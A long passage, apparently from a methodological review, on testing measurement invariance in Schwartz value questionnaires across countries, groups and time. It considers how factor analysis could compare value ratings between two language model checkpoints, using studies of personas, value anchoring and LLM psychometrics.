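Before comparing countries, Davidov found that in every country at least two pairs of values correlated too strongly to be modelled as separate values. Merging them left eight values in ten of the countries, but only five in the Czech Republic, Greece, Hungary, Ireland and Spain. The merged values were always neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so the result does not contradict the theory, but it suggests that two items per value are too few to separate all ten.

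To compare countries, Davidov used a seven-value model that had fitted the survey's first round. It merges universalism with benevolence, power with achievement, and conformity with tradition, and keeps security separate. In 11 of the 25 countries, even these seven values could not all be told apart, so configural invariance failed for the full set of countries. Across the other 14, the model had a comparative fit index (CFI) of .914. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI to .903, and requiring equal intercepts as well lowered it to .794.

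Davidov concluded that researchers could compare how values relate to each other and to other variables across the 14 countries, but not the mean importance of the values. The first conclusion is a judgement call, because CFI fell by .011 at the metric step, slightly more than the usual limit of .01, but the second is clear-cut by the same criterion. RMSEA, the other common index, rose only from .014 to .019 at the scalar step and stayed well within the range for close fit, so a researcher who relied on it alone would have compared the means.

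### Longer versions of the questionnaire

Questionnaires with more items per value have shown greater invariance. *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21* (Cieciuch and Davidov, 2012) tested both versions in Germany and Poland. The 40-item version reached scalar invariance for every value except stimulation, according to a summary in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014). Cieciuch and colleagues explain that having more items makes it easier to find the two invariant items per value that partial invariance requires.

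The 2014 study used an early form of the 57-item questionnaire for 19 values, with 3,011 people from convenience samples in eight countries. It left out nine items that related only weakly to the values they were meant to measure. An earlier exact test on the same data had found scalar invariance for 10 of the 19 values, though often not in every country. Only stimulation and one kind of self-direction had fully equal intercepts in all eight. Scalar invariance failed for personal security in Israel and Switzerland, and held only partially for societal security in every country. Seven values, including tradition and humility, failed the test in all eight countries.

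Cieciuch and colleagues then tested approximate invariance, which allows every parameter to differ slightly. With a prior variance of 0.01, the model was acceptable for 16 of the 19 values. It was not acceptable for stimulation, achievement and humility, so they raised the variance to 0.02, and the model became acceptable for those three too. They reported approximate scalar invariance for all 19 values, but acknowledged that a larger variance makes invariance easier to establish and that nobody had settled how large it may be. Because they chose the larger variance after seeing the first result, the evidence of invariance for those three values is weak.

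Stimulation passed the exact test in every country but failed the first approximate test, even though that test is supposed to be more lenient. This can happen because the two tests judge fit by different statistics. Individual items can also differ between countries when the model for a value fits acceptably overall. In Finland and Poland, for example, the intercept of an item about being creative differed by more than the prior allowed.

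### Gender and age in China

Scalar invariance can hold for one division of a sample and fail for another. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the current 57-item version, the PVQ-RR, to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. They tested four broad groups of values: self-transcendence, openness to change, conservation (which includes security) and self-enhancement. Constraining intercepts to be equal for men and women lowered CFI by at most .002, so the means of the two sexes were comparable.

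Requiring equal loadings across seven age groups was acceptable for three of the four groups of values. For self-enhancement, it lowered the comparative fit index (CFI) by .012, which exceeds the study's limit of .01, although the text describes all the changes at this step as below that limit. Requiring equal intercepts lowered CFI by between .024 and .032.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people of different ages may have different response styles, and that China's rapid development has given generations different values. Of these, only response styles explain unequal intercepts in the factor model, because the model already lets the latent means differ between groups. The intercepts could also differ because school pupils filled in the questionnaire on paper in class, while adults answered online. Cieciuch and colleagues cite earlier research in which online and paper versions of a value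 questionnaire gave invariant results, which makes this explanation less likely but does not exclude it. Comparing two checkpoints has the same weakness if the prompt or the sampling settings change along with the weights.

Personal security ranked first among people aged 31 to 40, while societal security ranked first in every other age group. Wang and colleagues attribute this to growing up in a market economy that rewarded individual ability. Because the invariance test failed, the reversal could also come from a difference in how that age group answers the security items.

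### The same countries over time

Davidov also compared the first two rounds of the European Social Survey, about two years apart, separately within each of 19 countries. All 19 passed the metric and scalar tests, nine with the original seven-value model and ten with a modified one. In eight of these ten, some values had to be merged, and in Belgium the intercepts of two items, on following rules and on showing one's abilities, had to be allowed to differ between the rounds. The result is less impressive than it sounds because Davidov made these changes after seeing that the original model fitted poorly.

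Even so, intercepts were far more stable within countries than between them:

| Groups compared | Questionnaire | Fall in CFI when intercepts are held equal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 countries | 21 items | .109 | Davidov |
| Two survey rounds, within each of 19 countries | 21 items | .001 to .009 | Davidov |
| Men and women in China | 57 items | .000 to .002 | Wang and colleagues |
| Seven age groups in China | 57 items | .024 to .032 | Wang and colleagues |

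Mean values also changed little between the rounds. Of 122 comparisons, 53 were statistically significant, but only 13 means changed by more than 0.15 and only three by more than 0.2. By comparison, the half-point rise in the invented security example would be large for a national population over two years.

The stability did not last over a longer period. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* covers 11 rounds of the survey from 2002 to 2024, with 374,565 respondents. Of the 35 countries that took part more than once, only 17 showed metric invariance over time. The model fitted less well in later years, and the structure of the values changed. The contrast with Davidov's result may be partly due to the stricter test, which held loadings equal over many rounds instead of two. When the researchers ignored the survey year, both covariances and patterns of mean values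 were comparable across countries, a more favourable result than Davidov's.

The European Social Survey draws a new sample in each round, so comparisons between rounds show whether a population's answers are comparable over time, but not whether individuals came to read the items differently. A shift in one part of the population could also offset an opposite shift in another. Two checkpoints that answer the same set of persona prompts are more like a panel, in which the same people answer repeatedly.

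### Response shift in patients

Health researchers have long run studies that follow the same people over time, although their questionnaires measure quality of life rather than values. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 such studies that looked for response shift, and researchers reported finding it in 130 of them (87 percent). Ortega-Gómez, Vicente-Galindo and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of response shift in health-related quality of life studies*, found a lower rate in studies from 2010 to 2020, where researchers detected it in 76 of 107 (71 percent).

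Neither percentage measures how common response shift is among patients. A study counts as a detection if it finds a shift in any of the parameters it tests, and most studies test many. Sawatzky and colleagues counted 4,868 possible shifts across the 150 studies, and the studies had detected 793 of them (16 percent).

The gap is wider for the 44 studies that used structural equation models, the family of methods that includes Oort's procedure. About 80 percent of these studies detected a shift, but only 7.7 percent of the 3,139 individual tests did. The studies ran an average of 71 tests each. If nothing had shifted, and each study had run 71 independent tests with a 5 percent false alarm rate, 97 percent of the studies would still have found at least one shift. Oort's initial test of all the constraints together is meant to prevent such false alarms, but the review accepted each study's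 conclusion regardless of how its researchers had reached it.

Detection rates also depend on the method. The most common one was the then-test, in which patients at follow-up rate again how they were at the start. If this rating differs from the original one, researchers infer that the patients' standards have changed, which is called recalibration. Researchers detected a shift in 39 percent of 1,004 then-tests, about five times the rate for structural equation models. Part of the difference may come from patients misremembering their earlier condition. Structural equation models also test for several kinds of shift, whereas the then-test covers only recalibration. When researchers used structural equation models to test for recalibration, they detected it in 16 percent of tests.

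The ranking of illnesses by how often response shift was detected also depends on whether studies or individual tests are counted. Ten of 11 studies of stroke patients detected response shift, but only 9 percent of their individual tests did. Seven of nine studies of orthopedic patients detected it, as did 53 percent of their tests. Eight of nine studies of people with no medical condition also detected response shift.

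Typical shifts appear to be small. For recalibration in structural equation models, the median was 0.22 standard deviations. However, researchers had found a shift in about 95 percent of the tests for which Sawatzky and colleagues could obtain an effect size from these models, compared with 7.7 percent of all the tests. The median therefore mostly describes detected shifts, and the average over all parameters is probably smaller.

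The counts can also be too low. Sawatzky and colleagues note that shifts in opposite directions may cancel out in a group average, and that latent-variable methods can miss a shift that affects most of the items.

### The dispute over whether comparisons need invariance

Value scales fail the scalar test so often that some researchers question whether it should decide which comparisons are legitimate. Christian Welzel, who created an index of "emancipative values" for international surveys, has questioned this for years. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, a reply posted on Maksim Rudnev's website, Welzel (2016) objected that focusing on how well items fit together leads researchers to reject useful scales. In his view, a scale is useful if it correlates strongly with the things it should correlate with, even if its items relate to each other differently from country to country.

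*Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) adds a statistical argument that much non-invariance arises because rating scales have fixed ends and populations have different means. Suppose that everyone's rating exactly matches the importance they give to security, except that no rating can go above 6. In one country, importance has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The limit affects very few people, and a straight line fitted to ratings against importance has a slope of 0.98. In another country, the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is the same. The limit lowers the ratings of 31 percent of people there, and the slope is only 0.69. A metric test would report unequal loadings, although people in both countries read the item and use the scale in the same way.

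If this argument is right, generational differences in values may have contributed to the failed test across Chinese age groups after all. The argument applies most directly to analyses that treat ratings as continuous. A model with thresholds can account for the limit on ratings because it places no ceiling on the underlying response. Davidov discusses the same concern and cites simulations in which skewed ratings had little effect on the risk of wrong conclusions.

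The limit also distorts the means. In this example, the true difference between the two countries is 1.5 points, but their mean ratings differ by about 1.3. The order of the means is still correct, so a researcher who only wants to know which country values security more would get the right answer despite the failed test.

Welzel and colleagues also regard value scales as formative, meaning that the items together make up the value, much as prices make up a price index. If so, the items need not correlate in the same way everywhere, and a factor model is the wrong test. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical justification for this view and overlook how hard it is to validate a formative scale. For the PVQ, the factor model seems the more natural choice, because Schwartz's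 method infers people's priorities from how similar they find themselves to each portrait, which assumes that the priorities influence the answers.

Meuleman and colleagues also object to relying on correlations with other variables, since these presuppose comparable scores. If people in richer countries rated every item higher, for instance, a value's mean would correlate with national wealth even if the value were equally important everywhere. A second commentary, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, supports this point with two simulations and data from the World Values Survey. It accepts Welzel and colleagues' point that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions. Welzel and colleagues' rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, presents a mathematical proof that differences in means on scales with fixed ends produce non-invariance. The proof establishes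 a mechanism, but not how much of a particular failure that mechanism explains.

Welzel's defence is harder to apply to a model update. Researchers can correlate mean value scores from dozens of countries with wealth or political institutions, but they cannot calculate a correlation from the single difference between two checkpoints. They would need other evidence about each checkpoint, such as how it behaves in tasks where security conflicts with another goal.

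In *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) reject the requirement for a different reason. They argue that when parameters differ between groups, there is no single correct way to define the difference between the groups, so researchers must choose a definition. Partial invariance is one choice, and they see no grounds for preferring it to the alternatives. They also defend deliberately fitting a model with equal parameters when the data show that the parameters are unequal.

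The earlier four-item example shows why this is reasonable. The estimated rise in the importance of security was 0.5 with items 1 to 3 as anchors and 0.7 when all four items counted equally. If items 1 to 3 concern personal safety and item 4 concerns a strong state, freeing the intercept of item 4 removes the state from the comparison of means. If the researcher's definition of security includes protection by the state, 0.7 may be the better figure. The definition does not explain the rise, however, and the extra rise on item 4 could still reflect a new reading of the phrase "strong state".

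Bratt takes a middle position in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, considering invariance valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of composite scores, such as scale averages. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite the dispute in *GYROval*, for which they gave 20 language models everyday dilemmas based on two value dimensions from Welzel's research with Ronald Inglehart. Changing how they posed the questions moved scores by more than 20 percent of the scale but largely preserved the order of the models. A stable order helps in ranking models, but it does not show whether a half-point rise in a model's score after an update is a change in values.

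The dispute concerns comparisons of means when the scalar test has failed. Many other comparisons do not depend on the result of that test. A researcher can always report that an item's average rating rose from 4.0 to 4.5, as long as the claim is about ratings. Comparisons within a single wave, such as whether one checkpoint rates security higher for cautious personas than for adventurous ones, do not require invariance across waves. Comparisons of covariances and unstandardized regression coefficients require only that loadings be equal, according to Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*.

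Comparing individual respondents requires more than scalar invariance. Sočan shows in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* that two people with the same total score but from different groups can have different expected values on the latent variable, unless the groups also have equal latent means and equally reliable scores. This is because the best estimate from an unreliable score is closer to the group mean than the score itself. With a reliability of .6, a persona that scores 5.0 on security has an expected value of 4.6 if its checkpoint's mean is 4.0 and 4.8 if that mean is 4.5.

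## Factor analysis of language model answers

Factor analysis estimates loadings from how answers vary together across respondents, and a checkpoint is only one respondent. The thousands of people in the European Social Survey differ in how much they value security, so those who rate one of the two security items higher tend to rate the other higher too. A researcher who gives a checkpoint the questionnaire once gets a single number per item and no covariances. To fit a factor model, the researcher has to create variation, and how they create it determines what the factors describe.

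Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, asked whether GPT-4 was one individual whose answers vary or a population from which each prompt draws a member. The field has not settled the matter since, according to the later position paper by Sühr and colleagues, which compared human tests to a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. It urges researchers to define and justify their choice of respondent. The main options are these:

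| Source of variation | One respondent is | Two items covary if |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | One run of the same prompt | One answer influences the other within a conversation |
| Paraphrased prompts | One wording | The same change of wording moves both |
| Conversation contexts | One conversation before the questionnaire | The same topic moves both |
| Persona prompts | One described person | The checkpoint attributes both priorities to the same people |
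| Many models | One model | The same differences in training move both |

### Variation within one checkpoint

The simplest approach is to run the same prompt many times. If the researcher asks each item in a separate conversation, every answer is an independent draw from the checkpoint's probabilities for that item. Any pairing of answers across items is then arbitrary, and the expected covariance between any two items is zero, however highly the checkpoint rates security. The answers therefore contain no common factors for a factor analysis to recover.

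If the checkpoint instead answers all the items in one conversation, each answer becomes part of the context for the next. A run that happens to start with a high rating for safe surroundings may continue with a high rating for a strong state. The items then covary, but the loadings describe how closely later answers follow earlier ones and may change if the researcher reorders the items.

A language model's answers often hardly vary. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues found too little variation for factor analysis even when they raised the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. To get more variation, they fixed the answer to the first of 60 items at one of the five options and let the models answer the other 59. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) varied a grid of parameters in 11 models. For one of them, GPT-4o mini, the item variances were close to zero, and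 so was Cronbach's alpha on every scale of a personality questionnaire.

Researchers who use the answer probabilities themselves still have to turn each distribution into one answer per respondent, as *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) points out. If a checkpoint gives ratings of 4 and 5 equal probability, taking the mean always gives 4.5, while drawing an answer gives a variance of 0.25 across draws. This choice affects the error variances in the factor model and any test of strict invariance.

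Paraphrasing the prompt also produces variation in the ratings, but the factors then describe sensitivity to wording. A checkpoint with firm priorities might give the same ratings under every paraphrase, so its items would not covary.

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had 21 models, now several generations old, hold a short simulated conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess before answering the 40 items of the PVQ. They asked each item separately after the same conversation, so one answer could not influence another. For every pair of topics, they correlated a model's rankings of the ten values. Without personas, the average correlation was .84 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, .47 for Llama 2 70B Chat and .30 for Phi-2, so in some models the topic could reorder the values. A factor analysis of such data would show which values the same topics raise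 together, and so describe how context affects the checkpoint. Every fine-tuned model in this comparison was also more stable than its base version, so post-training can remove the variation that the analysis would need.

### Personas as respondents

Persona prompts are the most common way to get enough variation. Let mᵢ(p) be the average rating that a checkpoint gives item i when it answers as persona p. If the researcher asks the items separately, then for two different items

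Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = Cov(mᵢ(p), mⱼ(p))

where the covariance on the right runs over the personas. All the covariance comes from differences between personas, so the list of personas is part of the measurement. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) used personas to maximise variability and drew nearly all their attributes at random with equal probability. Among real people, age, occupation and health are related. Independent draws remove those relations, along with any covariance between items that depends on them.

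The covariances also depend on what the checkpoint associates with each description. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, note that a prompt giving a persona's age as 65 may also make the checkpoint answer as if the persona were retired, in poor health or on a lower income. If retired personas give high ratings to both security items, the loadings reflect what the checkpoint associates with retired people and need not reflect how it answers without a persona.

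In some studies, the model writes the personas as well as answering the questionnaire as them. In *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, De Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024) had ChatGPT generate the personas. If two checkpoints each wrote their own personas, an update would change both the respondents and the way they answer.

To see why structure among personas may not hold within a single respondent, write the answer of persona p to item i on occasion t as

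Xᵢₚₜ = μᵢ + bᵢₚ + wᵢₚₜ

Here b is the persona's lasting deviation from the average and w is its deviation on that occasion. If the two are independent, the covariance matrix of the answers is the sum of a between-persona matrix and a within-persona matrix, which can differ from each other. Cautious personas may rate both safe surroundings and a strong state higher than adventurous ones do, which gives a positive covariance between personas. For any one persona, a preceding conversation about police violence may raise the rating of safe surroundings and lower that of a strong state, which gives a negative covariance within personas. Psychologists face the same problem with people. In a 2021 paper cited by Rozen and colleagues, Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle compared the structure of values between and within persons and found four different structures.

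A persona panel can therefore miss the effect of an update entirely. Suppose every persona answers as before, but the average security rating without a persona rises from 4.0 to 4.5. The persona data would show full invariance and no change in the latent mean, and researchers could not use them to tell whether the half-point rise was a change in values.

Some evidence from a model's internal activations suggests that the two kinds of answer overlap only in part. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracted two directions in these activations for each of Schwartz's ten values, one for values the model expresses by default and one for values a prompt tells it to express. The component that the two directions share reproduced Schwartz's circle, with 72.5 percent of the variance in two dimensions, but the component in which they differ did not. Part of the structure in persona data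 may therefore apply to the default respondent, but the analyst cannot assume that all of it does.

Personas are also unreliable respondents in some ways and too regular in others. Kovač and colleagues had models play 60 characters from Tolkien's novels and 50 real people, and checked whether the same personas ranked highest on a value after each conversation topic. The most stable model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, averaged correlations of .43 for the Tolkien characters and .50 for the real people. Two versions of GPT-3.5 averaged only .20 and .15 on the Tolkien characters. If personas at one checkpoint correlate at .43 across two topics, a correlation of .43 across two checkpoints is not evidence that the update changed anything.

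By contrast, answers can vary too little under identical conditions. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) gave the same personas a questionnaire repeatedly and fitted the Rasch model, in which all items have equal loadings. In two sets of 157 and 185 personas, a persona's estimated position varied between repetitions only 38 and 34 percent as much as the Rasch model implied, probably because much of a persona's deviation on an item recurs every time. Repeating the questionnaire would not average out such deviations, and treating the repetitions as independent respondents would overstate the sample size.

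### Factor models of personality answers

Most factor analyses of language models concern personality, usually the Big Five traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat 100 short persona descriptions and had them complete the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, as each persona. They then fitted several factor models that psychologists use for people. In the table of CFI values below, the first number in each pair comes from asking all the items in one conversation and the second from asking each item separately.

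| Respondents | One factor per trait | Three sub-factors per trait | All five traits in one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .49 / .47 | .61 / .46 | .32 / .29 |
| GPT-3.5 | .74 / .51 | .39 / .39 | .36 / .24 |
| GPT-4 | .78 / .74 | .55 / .50 | .58 / .53 |
| People | .79 | .90 | .71 |

None of these values reaches the usual cutoff of .95, even for people, and the human figure in the last column comes from a different questionnaire. People and language models differ most clearly in the middle column, where splitting each trait into three parts brings the human data close to an acceptable fit but leaves every language model far below it. Adding a further factor for the tendency to agree makes the fit acceptable or nearly so for people, but the software could not find a solution with this factor for the language models' answers. The small sample probably explains some of the misfit, since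 small samples tend to lower CFI and 100 respondents are few for a 60-item model.

Answers can have high reliability even when the factor model fits poorly. Llama 2's answers in one conversation had an average alpha of .94, above the human .87, but the RMSEA of the one-factor model was .65, about eight times the usual limit for reasonable fit. Alpha rises when items correlate, whatever the cause. Three years later, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* reported mean alphas between .79 and .86 under persona prompts, in line with human data, but the Big Five scores barely predicted how the models behaved, with correlations of about .06.

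Sühr and colleagues did not go on to test metric or scalar invariance. Since no human factor model fitted the language models' answers acceptably, they saw no point in adding equality constraints.

Newer models with more detailed personas come closer to the human structure. Zhang and Ma gave four models information about real survey participants, ranging from demographics alone to a full set of earlier answers, and had the models answer a Big Five questionnaire as each participant. Their network analysis grouped items by their direct links with one another, and these groups take the place of factors. Gemma 4 31B reproduced the expected five groups with every type of information. gpt-oss-120b matched the human grouping with four types, DeepSeek V4-Flash with three and Qwen 3.5 Plus with one. In most of the remaining comparisons, Zhang and Ma had to remove some items to obtain a common grouping.

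The loadings matched less well. No comparison between people and a model passed the test of metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, and the loadings were often stronger in the models. In a second dataset, fewer than half of the items differed, but even the human answers in that dataset did not separate cleanly into five groups.

Agreement between two sets of loadings also needs to be compared with chance. Researchers often measure agreement with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is the sum of the products of corresponding loadings divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares. If three items load .9, .7 and .5 in one group and .5, .7 and .9 in the other, the order is reversed, yet the coefficient is .90 because all the loadings are positive. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, therefore shuffled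 the items to see how much agreement chance would produce. They had given 37 models profiles of real Lithuanian employees and questionnaires about work to answer. On a work engagement scale, congruence with the human loadings was within the range expected by chance for 10 of the 37 models. The models' answers also varied less within each respondent, with a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for people.

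*AI Psychometrics* (2026) found more favourable results for questions about a product's ease of use and people's intention to buy it. All loadings exceeded .50 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and human respondents, so the items for each concept were correlated within each group. However, the study analysed each group separately. An item with a loading of .55 in one group and .95 in another would pass the .50 threshold in both but fail a test of metric invariance.

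### Schwartz's circle and value anchoring

Rozen and colleagues' study is still the most informative one on the structure of values in language model answers. They analyzed six models' answers with multidimensional scaling rather than a factor model. This method places the 19 values on a plane so that more highly correlated values lie closer together. They rotated and shifted each model's map to match one from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, then summed the remaining squared distances, where a sum of zero would be a perfect match.

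The results depended heavily on the prompt. Rozen and colleagues used five prompts, the first of which gave only the plain instructions. Three others told the models to answer as somebody with a certain name, as somebody with a certain age, gender, occupation and hobby, or as a persona the model had written itself. The fifth, the "value anchor", told them to answer as a person who cares about one particular value, such as protecting the natural environment from pollution. Each figure below is the lowest or highest distance across the six models and two temperatures.

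| Prompt | Lowest distance | Highest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Name | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Demographic description | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Persona written by the model | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Temperature alone could have a large effect. With plain instructions, the distance for Gemma 2 9B was 0.42 at a temperature of 0 and 0.82 at 0.7. A researcher who mistook these for results from two checkpoints would have concluded that the structure of the values had changed, although the weights were identical.

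Average scores were less sensitive. For many combinations of model and prompt, the model's ranking of the values correlated above .8 with the human ranking, although GPT-4 with plain instructions was a clear exception. So a model can rank the values much as people do without reproducing the correlations between those values.

The value anchor worked so well because of how the models filled in the rest of the profile. The anchored value received the highest ratings, its neighbours on the circle received slightly lower ones, and the ratings were lowest on the opposite side. Averaged over the anchors, the ratings roughly followed a sine curve. This pattern is enough to produce the circle. Suppose the values are evenly spaced at angles θ, and anchoring on value a gives value i the score

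μᵢ + A cos(θᵢ − θₐ)

where A is the strength of the effect. If the researcher uses each anchor equally often, the covariance between values i and j is (A²/2) cos(θᵢ − θⱼ), so their correlation is simply cos(θᵢ − θⱼ). Neighbours among 19 values would correlate at .95 and values on opposite sides at nearly −1, and scaling would return a perfect circle.

The circle therefore shows that the models associate the values in the way Schwartz's theory predicts, but not that the priorities of a single checkpoint, answering without a persona, vary in that way. Neighbouring values that correlate at .95 would also be almost impossible to separate in a factor analysis. Davidov had to merge neighbouring values in the human data for a similar reason.

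The expected structure may appear without any respondents. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) recovered the value dimensions from the wording of the PVQ items alone about as well as from human answers. It used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A language model that rated items according to their similarity in meaning could reproduce much of this structure regardless of its priorities.

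*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tested this more directly with eight models. Items in established questionnaires contain words that reveal which construct they measure, and the models could recognise it. When the researchers rewrote the items to make the construct less obvious, answers to items for the same construct became less consistent. Loadings may therefore partly measure how easily a model recognises that items share a construct. If an updated checkpoint were better at this, its loadings could rise and the metric test could fail even if its values had not changed.

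Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, fitted factor models to data on values, though not to questionnaire answers. They combined 33 models with 21 prompts that each emphasised a value to create 693 "subjects", then used another language model to infer values from what these subjects wrote. Schwartz's ten values fitted the data poorly, with a CFI of .23, and his four broader groups reached .56. A new system of five factors, including social responsibility and risk-taking, reached .68 on held-out data, still far below the common .95 threshold for good fit.

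The comparison also favoured the new system. Ye and colleagues had derived it from the same kind of data and removed values that did not load clearly, but had assigned values to Schwartz's categories by textual similarity. The 693 subjects are also not independent, since each model appears 21 times and each prompt 33 times, so the covariances mix differences between models with differences between prompts. If the prompts account for most of the variation, the factors again mainly describe associations between values.

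### Models as respondents

Treating each model as one respondent avoids personas. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed five candidate questionnaires and found that the original items were unsuitable for language models but that adapted versions were suitable. They used the best of the adapted versions.

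Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the total variance in scores. Four of the five traits correlated with each other at .92 or more, so they were practically one factor. Instruction-tuned models scored higher on socially desirable traits than their base versions. If models differ mainly in how far training has pushed them towards desirable answers, their scores on several desirable traits will rise and fall together, which would explain the merged factor. The tuning comparison alone does not prove this explanation.

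Differences between models may still be measurable even if they account for only 3 percent of the variance. If the other 97 percent were random variation between runs, the average of 30 runs would have a reliability of .48 and the average of 300 runs .90. But if most of it came from lasting differences between items or traits within each model, more runs would not help.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) started from behaviour specific to language models, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave 300 items to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each, and derived the factors from the answers instead of from a theory of human personality. He found five factors, including verbosity and responsiveness, that were replicable (congruence coefficients of at least .957) and reliable (alphas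 of at least .930).

The 750 completed questionnaires come from only 25 models, so after averaging over runs, the differences between models span at most 24 dimensions, however many items there are. More runs would measure these models' answers more precisely, but testing whether the factors describe models in general requires more models. Even a panel of 244 models may contain much less independent information than its size suggests, because some of them may share a pre-trained model. Sühr and colleagues note in their position paper that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built on very few pre-trained ones.

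The factors Contreras found were also only weakly related to the models' behaviour. He collected 2,500 samples of their open-ended behaviour and had 151 people rate them. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated at only .09 with the human ratings. Verbosity was a partial exception, at .40. Correcting for unreliable ratings made little difference for the other four factors, and the human raters agreed reasonably well with language models that judged the same samples. A clear factor structure therefore does not guarantee that the scores predict behaviour.

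The factor structure found across models is also a poor guide to how an update changes one of them. Models that refuse more requests may also rate security higher, because some companies train for caution in general. Refusals and security ratings would then load on a common factor. One developer could still release an update that makes its model refuse less without changing how it rates security.

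### The questionnaire or the respondent

Human factor models may have failed because human questionnaires lack configural invariance between people and language models, meaning that the items do not form the same factors in both. Alternatively, the structure may exist, but researchers may have looked for it among the wrong respondents.

For personality across models, the evidence favours the first explanation. Zierahn and colleagues used items suited to language models and a large panel, but the traits still merged. Contreras found distinct factors among 25 models with items written for the purpose, so the problem was not simply that models make bad respondents. In *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), Zierahn and colleagues also argue on conceptual grounds that language models' answers do not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality.

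With personas, the choice of respondent matters. For GPT-4 at a temperature of 0, the distance from the human value map fell from 0.92 with plain instructions to 0.23 with value anchors. The weights and the items were the same, so the questionnaire alone cannot explain the difference. Zhang and Ma's results with detailed personas also suggest that the choice of respondent matters.

Researchers should choose the respondent by the claim they want to make, not by whether a prompt produces the human structure. The value anchor produces that structure largely because it varies one value at a time and leaves the model to fill in the related ones. Personas are the right respondents for claims about how a checkpoint portrays different people. Claims about the priorities a checkpoint expresses to ordinary users require variation that occurs in ordinary use, such as different conversations.

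The evidence is much thinner for values than for personality. None of these studies fits a factor model to a language model's answers to the PVQ. The maps by Rozen and colleagues show whether values are arranged as expected, but they do not test whether three items share one factor or provide information about intercepts. Values also may not merge as the four personality traits did. Schwartz's theory requires opposing values to correlate negatively, and a general tendency to give desirable answers might raise benevolence while lowering power. A tendency to rate every item high would be more damaging because it adds the same positive amount to all the covariances and can hide the negative correlations.

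### From human comparisons to two checkpoints

A questionnaire can be invariant between two checkpoints even if it is not invariant between people and language models. Suppose the item on a strong state has a loading of 0.8 among people and 0.3 at both checkpoints. The metric test fails between people and either checkpoint, but the checkpoints have equal loadings, so the researcher can then test their intercepts.

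Failure to reproduce the human factor structure limits what a comparison between checkpoints means. If security and conformity formed one factor at both checkpoints, a researcher could establish scalar invariance for that factor and compare its means. But a rise in the combined factor could not be reported as a rise in security, because the two values are separate factors only in human data. The researcher also needs a configural model that fits both checkpoints, which may not be the one from the human literature.

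Researchers also cannot assume invariance between checkpoints. The position paper by Sühr and colleagues gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. Training a model on legal questions can raise its average score without making it more generally intelligent, so average scores may not be comparable between models with different training. Similarly, if a developer adds training data about national security, ratings of the item on a strong state may shift while ratings of the other security items stay the same.

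An update can also change how much respondents differ. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026), the standard deviations of Big Five scores were about 15 to 33 percent lower in fine-tuned models than in untuned ones. A smaller spread does not necessarily violate metric invariance, which allows latent variances to differ, but it can mislead an analyst who standardizes the answers separately at each checkpoint. For an item with a loading of 0.8, a latent variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.36, the standardized loading is 0.80. If the latent standard deviation falls by a third and nothing else changes, the standardized loading drops to 0.66. The item then looks like a weaker indicator, although its unstandardized loading is still 0.8.

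Few studies offer even indirect evidence on these points because, as *Probable but Not Valid* observes, studies that use language models as survey respondents usually report only one version of each model. In Zhang and Ma's first dataset, the five groups of items generally stayed the same when a model was given different information about the participants, except in gpt-oss-120b, and different models agreed more on the grouping when the personas were richer. *AI Psychometrics* includes two successive generations from one developer, Llama 2 and Llama 3, among its models. Llama 2 had alphas of only .68 for ease of use and .41 for purchase intentions, whereas all of Llama 3's loadings exceeded .50. This suggests that items can be much more consistent with each other in one generation than in the previous one. But the study put no equality constraints on the two models, and its questions were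 not about values.

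## Separating response bias from values with reverse-keyed items

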